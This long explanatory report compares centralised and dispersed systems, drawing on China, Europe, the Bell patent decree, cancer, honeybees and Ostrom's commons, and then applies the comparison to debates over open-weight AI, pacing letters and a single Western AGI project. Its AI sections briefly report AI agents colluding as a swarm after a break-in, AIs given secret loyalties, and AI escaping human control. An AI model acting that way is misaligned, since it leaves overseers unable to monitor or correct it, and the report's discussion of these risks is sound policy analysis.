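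Both accounts can be partly right, since a faction in Beijing may find it easier to win an argument if it can point to a county where its policy has worked. On either account, China was not a decentralised system, because the party could overrule any county. Its regions were modular, which made local trials possible but did not oblige anyone to use them. In 1958, for example, Mao's government moved almost the entire countryside into communes within months. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey believes that provincial experimentation has withered. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he writes that officials now chase crude targets such as the number of patents, and fill the registers with patents of little value.

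### Did Europe's divisions make it inventive?

The economic historian Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that competition between states protected Europe from stagnation, because a ruler who suppressed a useful idea or drove out skilled people would lose them to a rival. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, for example, Huguenot weavers and clockmakers took their skills to England, Prussia and the Dutch Republic.

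Joel Mokyr added in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe was divided politically but united intellectually. Scholars wrote to one another across borders in Latin and later French, so an author in a small state could reach readers all over the continent. The Inquisition banned Galileo from publishing in 1633, but it could not stop a printer in Leiden from publishing his next book in 1638. In this report's terms, Mokyr's Europe was polycentric, and its shared rules were those of scholarly argument. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) traces Europe's political division back to the fall of the Roman Empire, and argues that modern growth was possible only because no later ruler managed to rebuild the empire.

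Escape was not always possible. The philosopher Giordano Bruno spent years moving between Geneva, Paris, London and German towns, but after he returned to Italy, Venice handed him over to Rome, where the authorities burned him at the stake in 1600.

A bigger difficulty is that Europe overtook China only once, and a single case can't separate the effects of political division from those of Europe's many other differences from China, such as its coal deposits and access to the Americas. Europe had also been divided for about a thousand years before it pulled ahead. India spent long periods divided without an industrial revolution, and China made some of its most important advances, including movable type and gunpowder weapons, when the Song dynasty ruled most of the country. Defenders of the theory can reply that division was necessary but not sufficient, or that the Song innovated because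 they faced strong rivals to the north. Those replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. There is good evidence that particular people and books escaped suppression, but much weaker evidence that this explains Europe's rise.

### When Bell had to share its patents

A legal settlement in 1956 provides a cleaner test. The US government had sued to break up the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones and made its own equipment. The Defense Department lobbied against this, so Bell stayed whole. Instead, the settlement, a consent decree, made Bell license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and barred it from entering other industries. Researchers can therefore study the effect of opening the patents separately from the effect of a breakup.

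In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. Over the first five years, the decree increased these citations by 17%, or about 1,000. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose most, by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. Those companies had probably found it easier to negotiate licences before the decree.

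The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A newcomer could use Bell's technology to make a hearing aid or a computer, but had almost no buyers for a telephone. The published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), compares Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners and also finds a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

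This is strong evidence that many firms will find uses for an invention that its owner would not have found alone, but it does not show that many small firms would have made the invention. Bell Labs, the company's research arm, produced the transistor, the solar cell and much else, and its staff in 1950 included four future Nobel prizewinners in physics. A monopoly with secure profits could afford research that might not pay off for decades. If a government repeated the decree every few years, firms would expect to lose their patents and have less reason to do research. Bell's own work on its patented technologies declined somewhat after 1956, though by less than other companies' work increased.

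### How much competition?

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation, by forcing firms to improve, or discourages it, by reducing the profit from a new product. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) explains how both can happen. A firm compares its profit after innovating with its profit now, and competition affects both profits. The table uses invented profits for industries with two firms.

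| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms: gain from moving ahead | from 10 to 15 (gain of 5) | from 4 to 13 (gain of 9) |
| A firm that is behind: gain from catching up | from 2 to 10 (gain of 8) | from 1 to 4 (gain of 3) |

Strong competition lowers the profits of evenly matched firms, so each has more reason to get ahead. But it discourages a firm that has fallen behind, because catching up would only lead to a fierce price war. When competition is weak, firms that are behind soon catch up and then stay level, so most industries contain evenly matched firms and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already intense, one firm soon gets ahead and the one behind gives up, so most industries have a clear leader and more competition slows innovation. Innovation is therefore highest at a medium level of competition, and its relationship with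 competition is an inverted U.

Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how low profit margins were, and innovation by the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Patenting was highest where margins were about 5% of sales, close to the margin in a typical industry. Since a successful invention can itself reduce competition, they also looked at changes in competition caused by outside events, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found the same shape.

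Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, review the later research and judge that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, though Griffith also co-wrote the original paper. They add that the link between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. The results of the studies they cite vary a good deal. One found a negative link in the United States and another found a positive one in Spain. A study of American cartels found that members innovated more while their cartel lasted.

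As with banks, the strength of competition is only a rough guide to the number of decision centres. The finding supports breaking up an unchallenged monopoly more than it supports splitting an industry that is already competitive.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Some of the most famous technical achievements of the twentieth century came from centrally directed projects. The Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its peak and built atomic bombs in about three years. The Apollo programme landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy proposed it.

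Each project had a goal that anyone could recognise when it was reached, and its scientists already knew roughly how to get there. Scientists had discovered fission in 1938 and soon worked out that a chain reaction was possible. Apollo's engineers already had rockets that could reach orbit, and the laws of motion they needed had been known for centuries. An enormous amount of engineering remained, which a central body could fund and coordinate.

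But neither project relied on a single plan. The Manhattan Project paid for several ways of producing bomb material at once, and for two bomb designs. When its scientists found in 1944 that the simpler design would not work with plutonium, they could turn to the other. A central authority with enough money can therefore run parallel trials itself, if it is willing to fund the ones that fail.

People whose ideas are rejected find it harder to get a second chance inside a single organisation. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, wanted to land a small craft on the Moon while the main ship stayed in orbit. Several committees dismissed the idea, so in 1961 he wrote directly to one of NASA's most senior managers. NASA adopted the plan the following year. A less stubborn engineer might have given up, and there was no rival American moon programme to approach.

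Central projects have done less well when nobody knew how to reach the goal. In 1971 President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and reached the Moon. The resulting programme funded valuable research, but the American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. Cancer turned out to be many diseases, and no one at the centre could have scheduled discoveries that depended on biology nobody yet understood.

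Frey similarly argues that, in whole economies, centralised bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technology, while decentralised systems are better at discovery. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones because manufacturers coordinated closely with their suppliers. About two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes rather than creating new products. The same close ties made it hard for new firms to enter, and Japan fell behind when growth shifted to software. Western Europe likewise grew quickly after 1945 by adopting American methods, and struggled once it had few left to adopt. The Soviet Union built a town for electronics research, Zelenograd, but officials in Moscow directed its work, whereas engineers in Silicon Valley moved freely between competing start-ups.

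The pattern is suggestive, but growth slows in any country that runs out of methods to copy, whoever makes the decisions. Japan and Western Europe reached that point around the time computers were changing industry, so it is hard to tell how much of their slowdown came from their institutions. The Soviet Union was also ahead of every other country when it launched the first satellite. Sputnik fits better with the idea that centralised systems do well when they know what the goal is and how to reach it, even if nobody has reached it before. People often can't tell until afterwards whether a problem is of that kind.

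### Why more innovation can mean less safety

None of these studies measured whether the innovations did more good than harm. Frequent citations show that later inventors found a patent useful, but a patent for a nerve gas may be cited as often as one for a medicine.

The benefit of many trials also depends on being able to drop the failures. If the best of ten sewage treatments is typically 1.5 standard deviations above average, the worst is typically as far below it. The worst treatment does little harm if the town can go back to its old method after a year, as the government does with a bad reform in Qian and colleagues' model. But if it poisons the groundwater for a century, each extra trial increases the danger as well as the chance of a discovery.

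Imitation can spread a harmful invention before anyone notices the harm. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, developed a new refrigerant to replace gases that sometimes killed people when their refrigerators leaked. It was a CFC, one of a group of chemicals that are neither poisonous nor flammable, and manufacturers around the world adopted them. In 1974, 46 years later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Competing firms eventually developed substitutes, but it took an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to make countries phase out CFCs.

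Brandeis praised state experiments on the condition that they take place "without risk to the rest of the country." A welfare scheme that fails in Ohio meets that condition fairly well, but releasing a gas there does not, because the gas spreads to other states.

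## Can a decentralised system hold together and stay decentralised?

Galileo could publish in Leiden because the Inquisition had no power there. If one ruler had conquered all of Europe, Galileo would have lost that option. A decentralised system can lose its advantages if one part absorbs the others, and it can fall apart if each part takes what it can from the rest. Bodies and insect colonies face similar dangers, and biologists have worked out in some detail what holds them together.

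### How a body controls its cells

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes an animal's body as a system of cooperation between cells, and cancer as a breakdown of that cooperation. Healthy cells limit how often they divide, die when they are damaged or no longer needed, specialise in different tasks, share food and oxygen, and maintain the tissue around them. A cancer cell breaks some of these rules and leaves more descendants than its neighbours, although those descendants usually die with the body. The paper calls this rule-breaking "cheating", though the cell has no intentions.

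Several controls hold cancer back, and no single organ runs them. A tumour has to get past them all. Damage to a cell's DNA can trigger the cell's death. The lining of the intestine consists of many small pits, each renewed by a few stem cells, so a mutant cell may struggle to spread beyond its own pit. Immune cells patrol the body and kill abnormal cells.

Elephants have about 100 times as many cells as humans, so they would get far more cancer if every cell carried the same risk. They don't, probably because large animals have evolved stronger controls. Elephants, for example, carry many copies of TP53, a gene that helps to suppress tumours. A system with more parts can therefore be as safe as a smaller one, but it may need more enforcement.

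Tumours can also defeat the controls. Some evade the immune system or even grow faster because of the inflammation it causes. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that cells in advanced tumours may start cooperating, for instance by growing blood vessels that feed them all.

Bodies have good controls because animals without them tended to die before they could reproduce. Firms face some similar selection, but there is only one international system, so selection has not eliminated badly designed ones.

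### How honeybees police one another

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Few do so while the colony has a queen, and only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

Relatedness helps to explain why. Natural selection favours helping relatives in proportion to the genes they share. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son, who is her brother. Her average relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many workers share her father. If the queen has mated equally with *k* males, it is 0.125 + 0.25/*k*.

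| Males the queen mates with | Worker's relatedness to a brother | Worker's relatedness to another worker's son |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. A worker would therefore pass on the most genes if she laid eggs and all the other workers left reproduction to the queen. She cannot stop the others from laying, but she gains by removing their eggs.

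In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether workers remove eggs laid by other workers by placing eggs in 20 colonies. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs survived, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs. The experiment may greatly overstate how many queen-laid eggs are lost to policing, because the researchers moved the eggs with forceps. When later researchers left queen-laid eggs in place, workers removed fewer than 10% of them over two days.

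Relatedness may only partly explain why workers police one another. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports that they also do so because policing makes the colony more efficient.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. Where policing was more effective, fewer workers had active ovaries (a correlation of −0.94). Among honeybees, policing stopped about 98% of worker reproduction, and only 0.07% of workers had active ovaries. In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, policing stopped 41%, and 32% of workers had active ovaries. This suggests that policing works mainly by deterrence, because workers gain little from laying eggs that other workers will eat.

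Enforcement can be dispersed. In the four species where only workers police, policing was 98 to 100% effective, compared with 41 to 94% in the six where the queen does some or all of it. Ten species are a small sample, and some colonies may be too large for one queen to patrol. The workers are also defending the queen's near-monopoly on reproduction, and they stop policing when she is gone. So the bees show that many individuals can enforce a rule without a leader, but not that such enforcement keeps power dispersed.

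### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

People who share a fishery or a canal each gain by taking more than their share. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom examined communities that had nonetheless managed shared resources for a long time. Until the 1980s, many scholars had thought that only government control or private ownership could prevent overuse. Ostrom proposed eight design principles that seemed to explain the communities' success.

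Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás checked these principles against 77 cases in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). A case supports a principle if a community followed it and succeeded, or did not follow it and failed. Cox and colleagues split three of the principles in two.

| Principle | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
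| The resource has clear boundaries | 29 | 13 |
| 2. Rules on use suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Users' benefits match what they contribute | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 36 | 13 |
| 4. Monitors check the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes cheaply and locally | 32 | 10 |
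| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Local bodies belong to larger ones | 34 | 17 |

The strongest support was for monitors who answer to the users. Of the communities with such monitors, 27 of 28 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without them. In Nepal, villagers around one forest hired and supervised their own guards. At another forest, local authorities paid the guards and users had no oversight of them, and by the end of the study people were cutting too much timber. Monitoring can also take very little effort. Farmers in one Peruvian village irrigate their fields one section at a time, so everyone can see who is taking water.

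These figures probably overstate how much the principles help. Many cases gave no information on several principles, and researchers may have looked harder for good rules in communities that were doing well. The condition of a resource can also affect how a community manages it. One Indian study found that forests with guards were in worse condition, and the researchers' explanation was that villagers hired guards after a forest had deteriorated. *Reflecting on the next generation of models for community-based natural resources management* (2010) judged that about as many community schemes seemed to have failed as succeeded.

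The last two principles also depend on authorities outside the community. A government can override local rules, but users may need its help against outsiders. At Chilika Lake in India, newcomers began competing with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and four villagers were shot in the resulting violence in 1999. The successful communities Ostrom studied are therefore better examples of polycentric systems than of groups managing entirely on their own.

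### Do states stop one another from taking over?

States have no government above them to protect the weak from the strong. According to balance-of-power theory, they protect themselves by arming or forming alliances when one state becomes too powerful. If they did this reliably, power would stay divided among them without anyone having to enforce the division.

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, examined eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years, most of them outside modern Europe. They found no general tendency towards a balance of power. States often tried to resist a rising power, but Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin each came to dominate their neighbours. We cannot estimate from these cases how often this happens, because the researchers did not choose them at random, but they are enough to refute the claim that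 a balance always restores itself.

Qin was one of seven large states in the third century BC. Together, the other six had more people and soldiers, and they formed alliances against Qin several times. But each state was better off if the others did the fighting, and Qin made separate deals with some of them. Between 230 and 221 BC, it conquered them one by one.

The weaker states may even help to destroy one another. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* studies ancient systems with three major powers, including China's Three Kingdoms, and argues that when one suddenly declines, each of the other two has a strong incentive to prey on it before the other does.

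Napoleon and Hitler both failed to unite Europe under their rule, but powers at its edge or beyond it, such as Russia and the United States, did much to defeat them. Wohlforth and colleagues argue that one state is more likely to dominate if it can govern what it conquers, and less likely if the system expands to include new powers. Today's international system covers the world, so no new power can arrive from outside it, but an existing one can still grow. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no equal, and scholars disputed whether other states were balancing against it. China has since become a serious rival, largely through economic growth.

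### Why some markets concentrate

A firm can take over a market without using force. If it costs $100 million to write a program and $1 to supply each copy, a firm with ten million customers spends $11 per customer, while a firm with one million spends $101. The larger firm can attract more customers by charging less, and still make a profit. Economists call this increasing returns. Larger firms also have an advantage when a product becomes more useful as more people use it, as with a telephone network.

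The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s that small early accidents can decide which firm wins such a market, even if its product isn't the better one. Suppose two firms compete and one has 60% of the customers. If firms win new customers in proportion to their share, it wins 60% of them, and its share may settle almost anywhere. But if its size helps it win 69% of them, and the larger firm's advantage keeps growing with its share, one firm eventually takes nearly the whole market.

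Most markets do not end this way. A restaurant can serve only so many people, and diners want different food. New technology can also destroy an established firm's advantage, as smartphones did when Nokia was the largest maker of mobile phones. Increasing returns therefore explain why some markets concentrate, but they do not guarantee that a dominant firm will stay dominant.

Competition law can block mergers, stop a large firm from shutting out its rivals, or force it to share technology, as the Bell settlement did in 1956. It can also break up a firm. In 1984 another settlement split off Bell's local telephone business into seven regional companies. This opened long-distance calling to more competition, but by the end of 2006 mergers had reduced the seven to three. A break-up changes who owns a business without removing the advantages of size, so regulators have to keep watching the market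 afterwards.

The law can also act too late. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025, nearly five years after the case began. Courts can still restrain a monopolist after such a delay, but they cannot easily replace competitors that closed or never started. US law also allows a firm to win a monopoly simply by having a better product.

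### Do centralised systems last?

A system that has become centralised may later decentralise again. Some centralised governments correct their own mistakes, as China's did when it allowed household farming after Mao's death, while others fall apart. The New Statesman (2023) describes how the late Soviet Union's armed forces starved its domestic industry of resources, as has often happened in strong nations. Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt to reform the country in the 1980s helped to end it, because he loosened censorship and allowed competitive elections, which gave the Soviet republics a chance to break away.

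Yet failure does not always bring down a government. North Korea's ruling family stayed in power through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. When an autocracy does fall, another may replace it. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found in 2014 that this had happened in more than half of cases since the Second World War.

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman analysed the lifespans of 41 ancient empires. They lasted about 220 years on average, and old empires seemed no more likely to collapse in a given century than young ones. At that rate, an empire of any age has roughly a 63% chance of surviving another hundred years. So age alone is no reason to expect a centralised system to become fragile. Nearly all these empires had neighbours who could invade them or shelter their opponents. A singleton would have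 none, so it might last much longer.

### When dispersal lasts

These cases suggest that a system stays decentralised if no unit can grow much faster than the others for long, if the others can see when a unit breaks the rules, and if they can act together before it becomes too strong to stop. Nobody has tested the three conditions together, but simple arithmetic shows why growth rates matter so much.

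Suppose *n* units start out equal, and one grows by a fraction *g* more than the others each year. It will be as large as all the others combined after ln(*n* − 1) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Yearly growth advantage | Ten units | A hundred units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 221 years | 462 years |
| 10% | 23 years | 48 years |
| 100% | 3 years | 7 years |

Ten times as many units only about doubles the time available, while a large growth advantage can cut it from centuries to a few years. A five-year lawsuit would restrain a firm with a 10% growth advantage over nine rivals in time, but would be too late if the firm doubled in size relative to them every year.

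The other units also lose time if they cannot see what is happening. Peruvian farmers notice at once when a neighbour takes too much water, but a tumour may grow for years before anyone finds it. Even when the danger is obvious, each unit may wait for the others to act. Qin's rivals could see its armies coming and were together stronger than Qin for much of that time, but they did not stay united long enough to stop it.

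## How the two sides apply these arguments to advanced AI

The leading AI companies think they may soon automate AI research. The first developer to do so might improve its systems much faster than its rivals, and a large growth advantage can concentrate power within a few years. Whether power can stay dispersed is therefore a pressing question. Some people respond by trying to spread AI as widely as possible, others by trying to keep it in fewer hands. Both groups borrow their arguments from biology, economics and politics.

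### What could be centralised

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computer chips can run it. At least five things could therefore be centralised or dispersed.

| | Dispersed | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Many companies and states train advanced models | One project trains them |
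| Model weights | Anyone can download them | The developer keeps them secret |
| Computing hardware | Anyone can buy powerful chips | A few governments decide who may have them |
| Rule-making | Each country or company sets its own rules | One body sets rules for all |
| Running the systems | Users run models on their own machines | A few companies run them and can switch them off |

Kimi K3, for example, came from a single Chinese company, Moonshot AI, but its weights are open, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Conversely, a country might have ten developers who all keep their weights secret and need a licence from the same regulator.

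A person can therefore consistently favour dispersal in one row and central control in another. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the company was not advocating a ban on open-weight models. He wanted governments to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian states and to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted them to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

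Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how AI could change free societies, calls concentration of power the largest long-term risk in *These Parchment Barriers* (September 2026). He argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, but a state with autonomous weapons and income from data centres might not. Yet in July, according to LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* (2026), Ball described open-weight models as ungovernable once released. He opposed banning Chinese models, but suggested that government agencies could create enough legal uncertainty to deter regulated companies from using them.

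### Naam's plural future

In July 2026, Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and novelist, made a broad case for dispersal that contrasts two futures. In the "singleton" future, the most trustworthy people build one extremely powerful AI before anyone else does, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. (Bostrom's singleton could also be a human government.) In the "plural" future, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and people are safer because they can defend themselves and check one another's power.

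Naam expects accidents and misuse in the plural future. But he argues that concentrated power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. The evidence on autocrats and China's famine supports his fear of concentrated power, but it does not show that giving everyone a powerful tool is safe. The two futures also leave out arrangements in between, such as a few regulated companies. In an interview that November, however, Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, considered several competing companies with closed models much less risky than one, and thought open weights would reduce the risk further.

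Naam mainly compares AI to the printing press. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI called for full control over the presses because they could spread evil, and within two decades Luther's theses were circulating in print across Germany. Naam thinks AI resembles the press, the internet and the mobile phone more than it resembles nuclear weapons. His interviewers, from the publication Superalignment, also compare a world of many AIs to a diverse biome with dispersed immune defences.

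The printing analogy fits AI as a source of knowledge better than it fits AI that can act for itself, because a press cannot break into a computer network. Naam expects such break-ins to get worse in the near term because attackers adapt quickly, but he thinks software defenders will eventually have the advantage. He also wants people to use their AIs to check other people's AIs, which works only if the AIs don't collude. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, cites a recent break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents that should have worked independently found ways to communicate and began acting as a swarm.

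Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk." Evidence that a small group could use a model to make a deadly virus might not meet that test, because the model would not be acting by itself. Yet such misuse is one of the main worries of people who want tighter control.

### Switzerland and the personal computer

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, starts from the balance between attack and defence. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier, such as vaccines, air filters and more secure software. He called this d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the *d* can also stand for "decentralised". He argues that people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector, and gives the example of Switzerland, whose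 mountains made it hard to conquer and so helped its people govern themselves.

Buterin wants defensive technology to be widely dispersed, but he allowed for stronger measures in case defences are not ready in time. In January 2025 he suggested making people who develop or use AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he favoured creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial-scale AI hardware would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running.

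In *All Watched Over* (2026), published on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, draws an analogy with the history of computing. In the 1960s, computers were huge and expensive, and many people associated them with the military. A group of Californian enthusiasts believed that small, cheap computers could give ordinary people more freedom, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

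Barak admits that AI is moving towards centralisation, because developers make models more capable by using more chips, data and electricity. He worries that power will by default become concentrated in a few organisations or in the AI itself. He therefore also draws on politics, arguing that the United States has thrived for 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints or geniuses. In his view nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a well-meaning AI. He accepts that the dangers of AI are real, but so were the Soviet spies of the McCarthy era, and he thinks they did not justify the freedoms Americans lost.

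Falling costs helped the computing enthusiasts. But if larger AI systems keep outperforming smaller ones, Barak's hope depends on laws and institutions, and the essay does not explain which ones would be enough.

### The open-weights letter

Companies made a more commercial case for dispersal in Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories at its launch (Fortune, 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the companies acted because Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and they wanted to dissuade the US government from restricting open weights.

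Their economic analogy is open-source software, which anyone can read and change and which now supports most of the internet. They argue that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in open-weight models, and that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. They warn that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". They also want the government to help start-ups and researchers get access to computing power.

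The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. This weakens the analogy with software. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, most users want the fix. But if the flaw is that a model will help someone design a virus, the people who want that help will keep the old version. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to whoever runs them. Google and OpenAI signed the letter while keeping their most capable models closed.

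Amodei, whose company did not sign, doubts that defenders will keep up in biology. He fears that capable models could help attackers quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. He and Naam could both be right, because a company can often repair its software in days, while vaccinating a country takes much longer. Wide access may therefore be safer for AI's software capabilities than for its biological ones.

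Basu uses a nuclear analogy to argue for having rivals. The only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly on them, and he argues that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and others had acquired the bomb. But the monopoly began in the last weeks of a world war and lasted four years, so it is hard to separate its effects from those of the war. Nuclear deterrence also depends on knowing whom to retaliate against, and a government might never find out who released a virus.

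### More projects, more chances

One reader replied to Naam's July essay that more models create more possibilities of disaster, and suggested imagining "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". This is the unilateralist's curse applied to projects that might each independently create an AI that nobody can control.

Competition may also make each project more dangerous, because one that pauses for tests falls behind. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if it has no rivals, and a 3% chance if it is racing. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1% with one project, about 5% with five that don't race, and about 14% with five that do. In this invented example, racing accounts for more than two-thirds of the increase from 1% to 14%, and governments might be able to restrain it without merging the projects.

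The calculation assumes that one project's failure would be a disaster for everyone. Naam would probably dispute this, since he expects many AIs to check one another. If he is wrong, each new project adds to the danger, even if its staff are as careful as everyone else's.

### Slowing down together

Coordination is another way to stop a race besides merging projects, and *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, asks for it. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, all employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warn that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that every company and country is under intense pressure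 not to slow down alone.

The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they want to be able to coordinate later and are not asking anyone to slow down now. They also do not propose a single developer. Many companies could keep competing under shared limits, which would make the system polycentric.

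Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a game where each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If the comparison holds, each company would gain by breaking a promise to slow down, so someone must be able to punish those that do. But companies may be more like the residents of Hirshleifer's island, who will each build a dyke once they are sure that the others will. In that case, they mainly need a reliable way to check on one another. In September a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) urged companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, without waiting for slower government action.

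Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the open-weights letter, and many of their employees signed the pacing letter. The two requests are compatible in principle, because the first is about who may have a model and the second is about how fast developers build better ones. They could still conflict in practice, because if the most capable models were open, anyone with enough chips could use them to continue the research during a pause.

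Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. She was responding to Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who warned in November that people could lose control of self-improving AI and urged the whole industry to leave its "default path". A worldwide ban would need central rule-making as strong as a single project would, because someone would have to stop developers everywhere.

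### Should the West have a single project?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the case for merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Forethought is an organisation that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson call the paper a rough research note, and it compares arguments rather than data.

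Merging Western AI companies into one project would end the races between them, but teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain the companies without a merger. Competition can improve safety, because companies may scrutinise rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or compete for customers who want safer products. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead, which would give the United States more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But the project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might speed up in response. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it hard to stop.

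Hadshar and Davidson see a clearer danger that the project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and it would work more closely with the US government. These conditions would make it easier for a small group to seize power, for example by giving AI systems secret loyalties. The project's designers could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But the project would follow those checks as a matter of policy, while a company with rivals has to satisfy customers to survive. Madison similarly thought that officials with their own powers and ambitions would limit one another better than written rules would.

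The last consideration is the security of the weights. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to develop it. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more resources for defending them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it might face stronger and earlier attacks. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging projects would make theft harder but increase the motive for it. They think a merger would do more to keep the weights from other thieves than from China, which would have the resources and motive to keep trying.

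They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They could change their minds if they came to believe that only a merged project could keep its weights secure, or that regulation could not stop Western companies from racing. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. A reader who thinks that risk is much higher could accept the rest of their analysis and still favour a merger. They believe that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects, which is close to the view that structure matters most.

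### A coalition modelled on Intelsat

William MacAskill, a philosopher who also works at Forethought, tentatively favours a single project if several democracies control it. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he takes as his model Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. His conditions, roughly in order of importance, are that:

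- governments could realistically agree to the project
- it has at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can afford to slow down
- no single country ends up controlling superintelligence
- countries outside it benefit too, so that they have less reason to race or steal the weights
- it avoids settling major questions permanently, where possible.

The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train AI above a certain scale without the project's permission. The project would encrypt its weights and divide them among the founders, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down its data centres.

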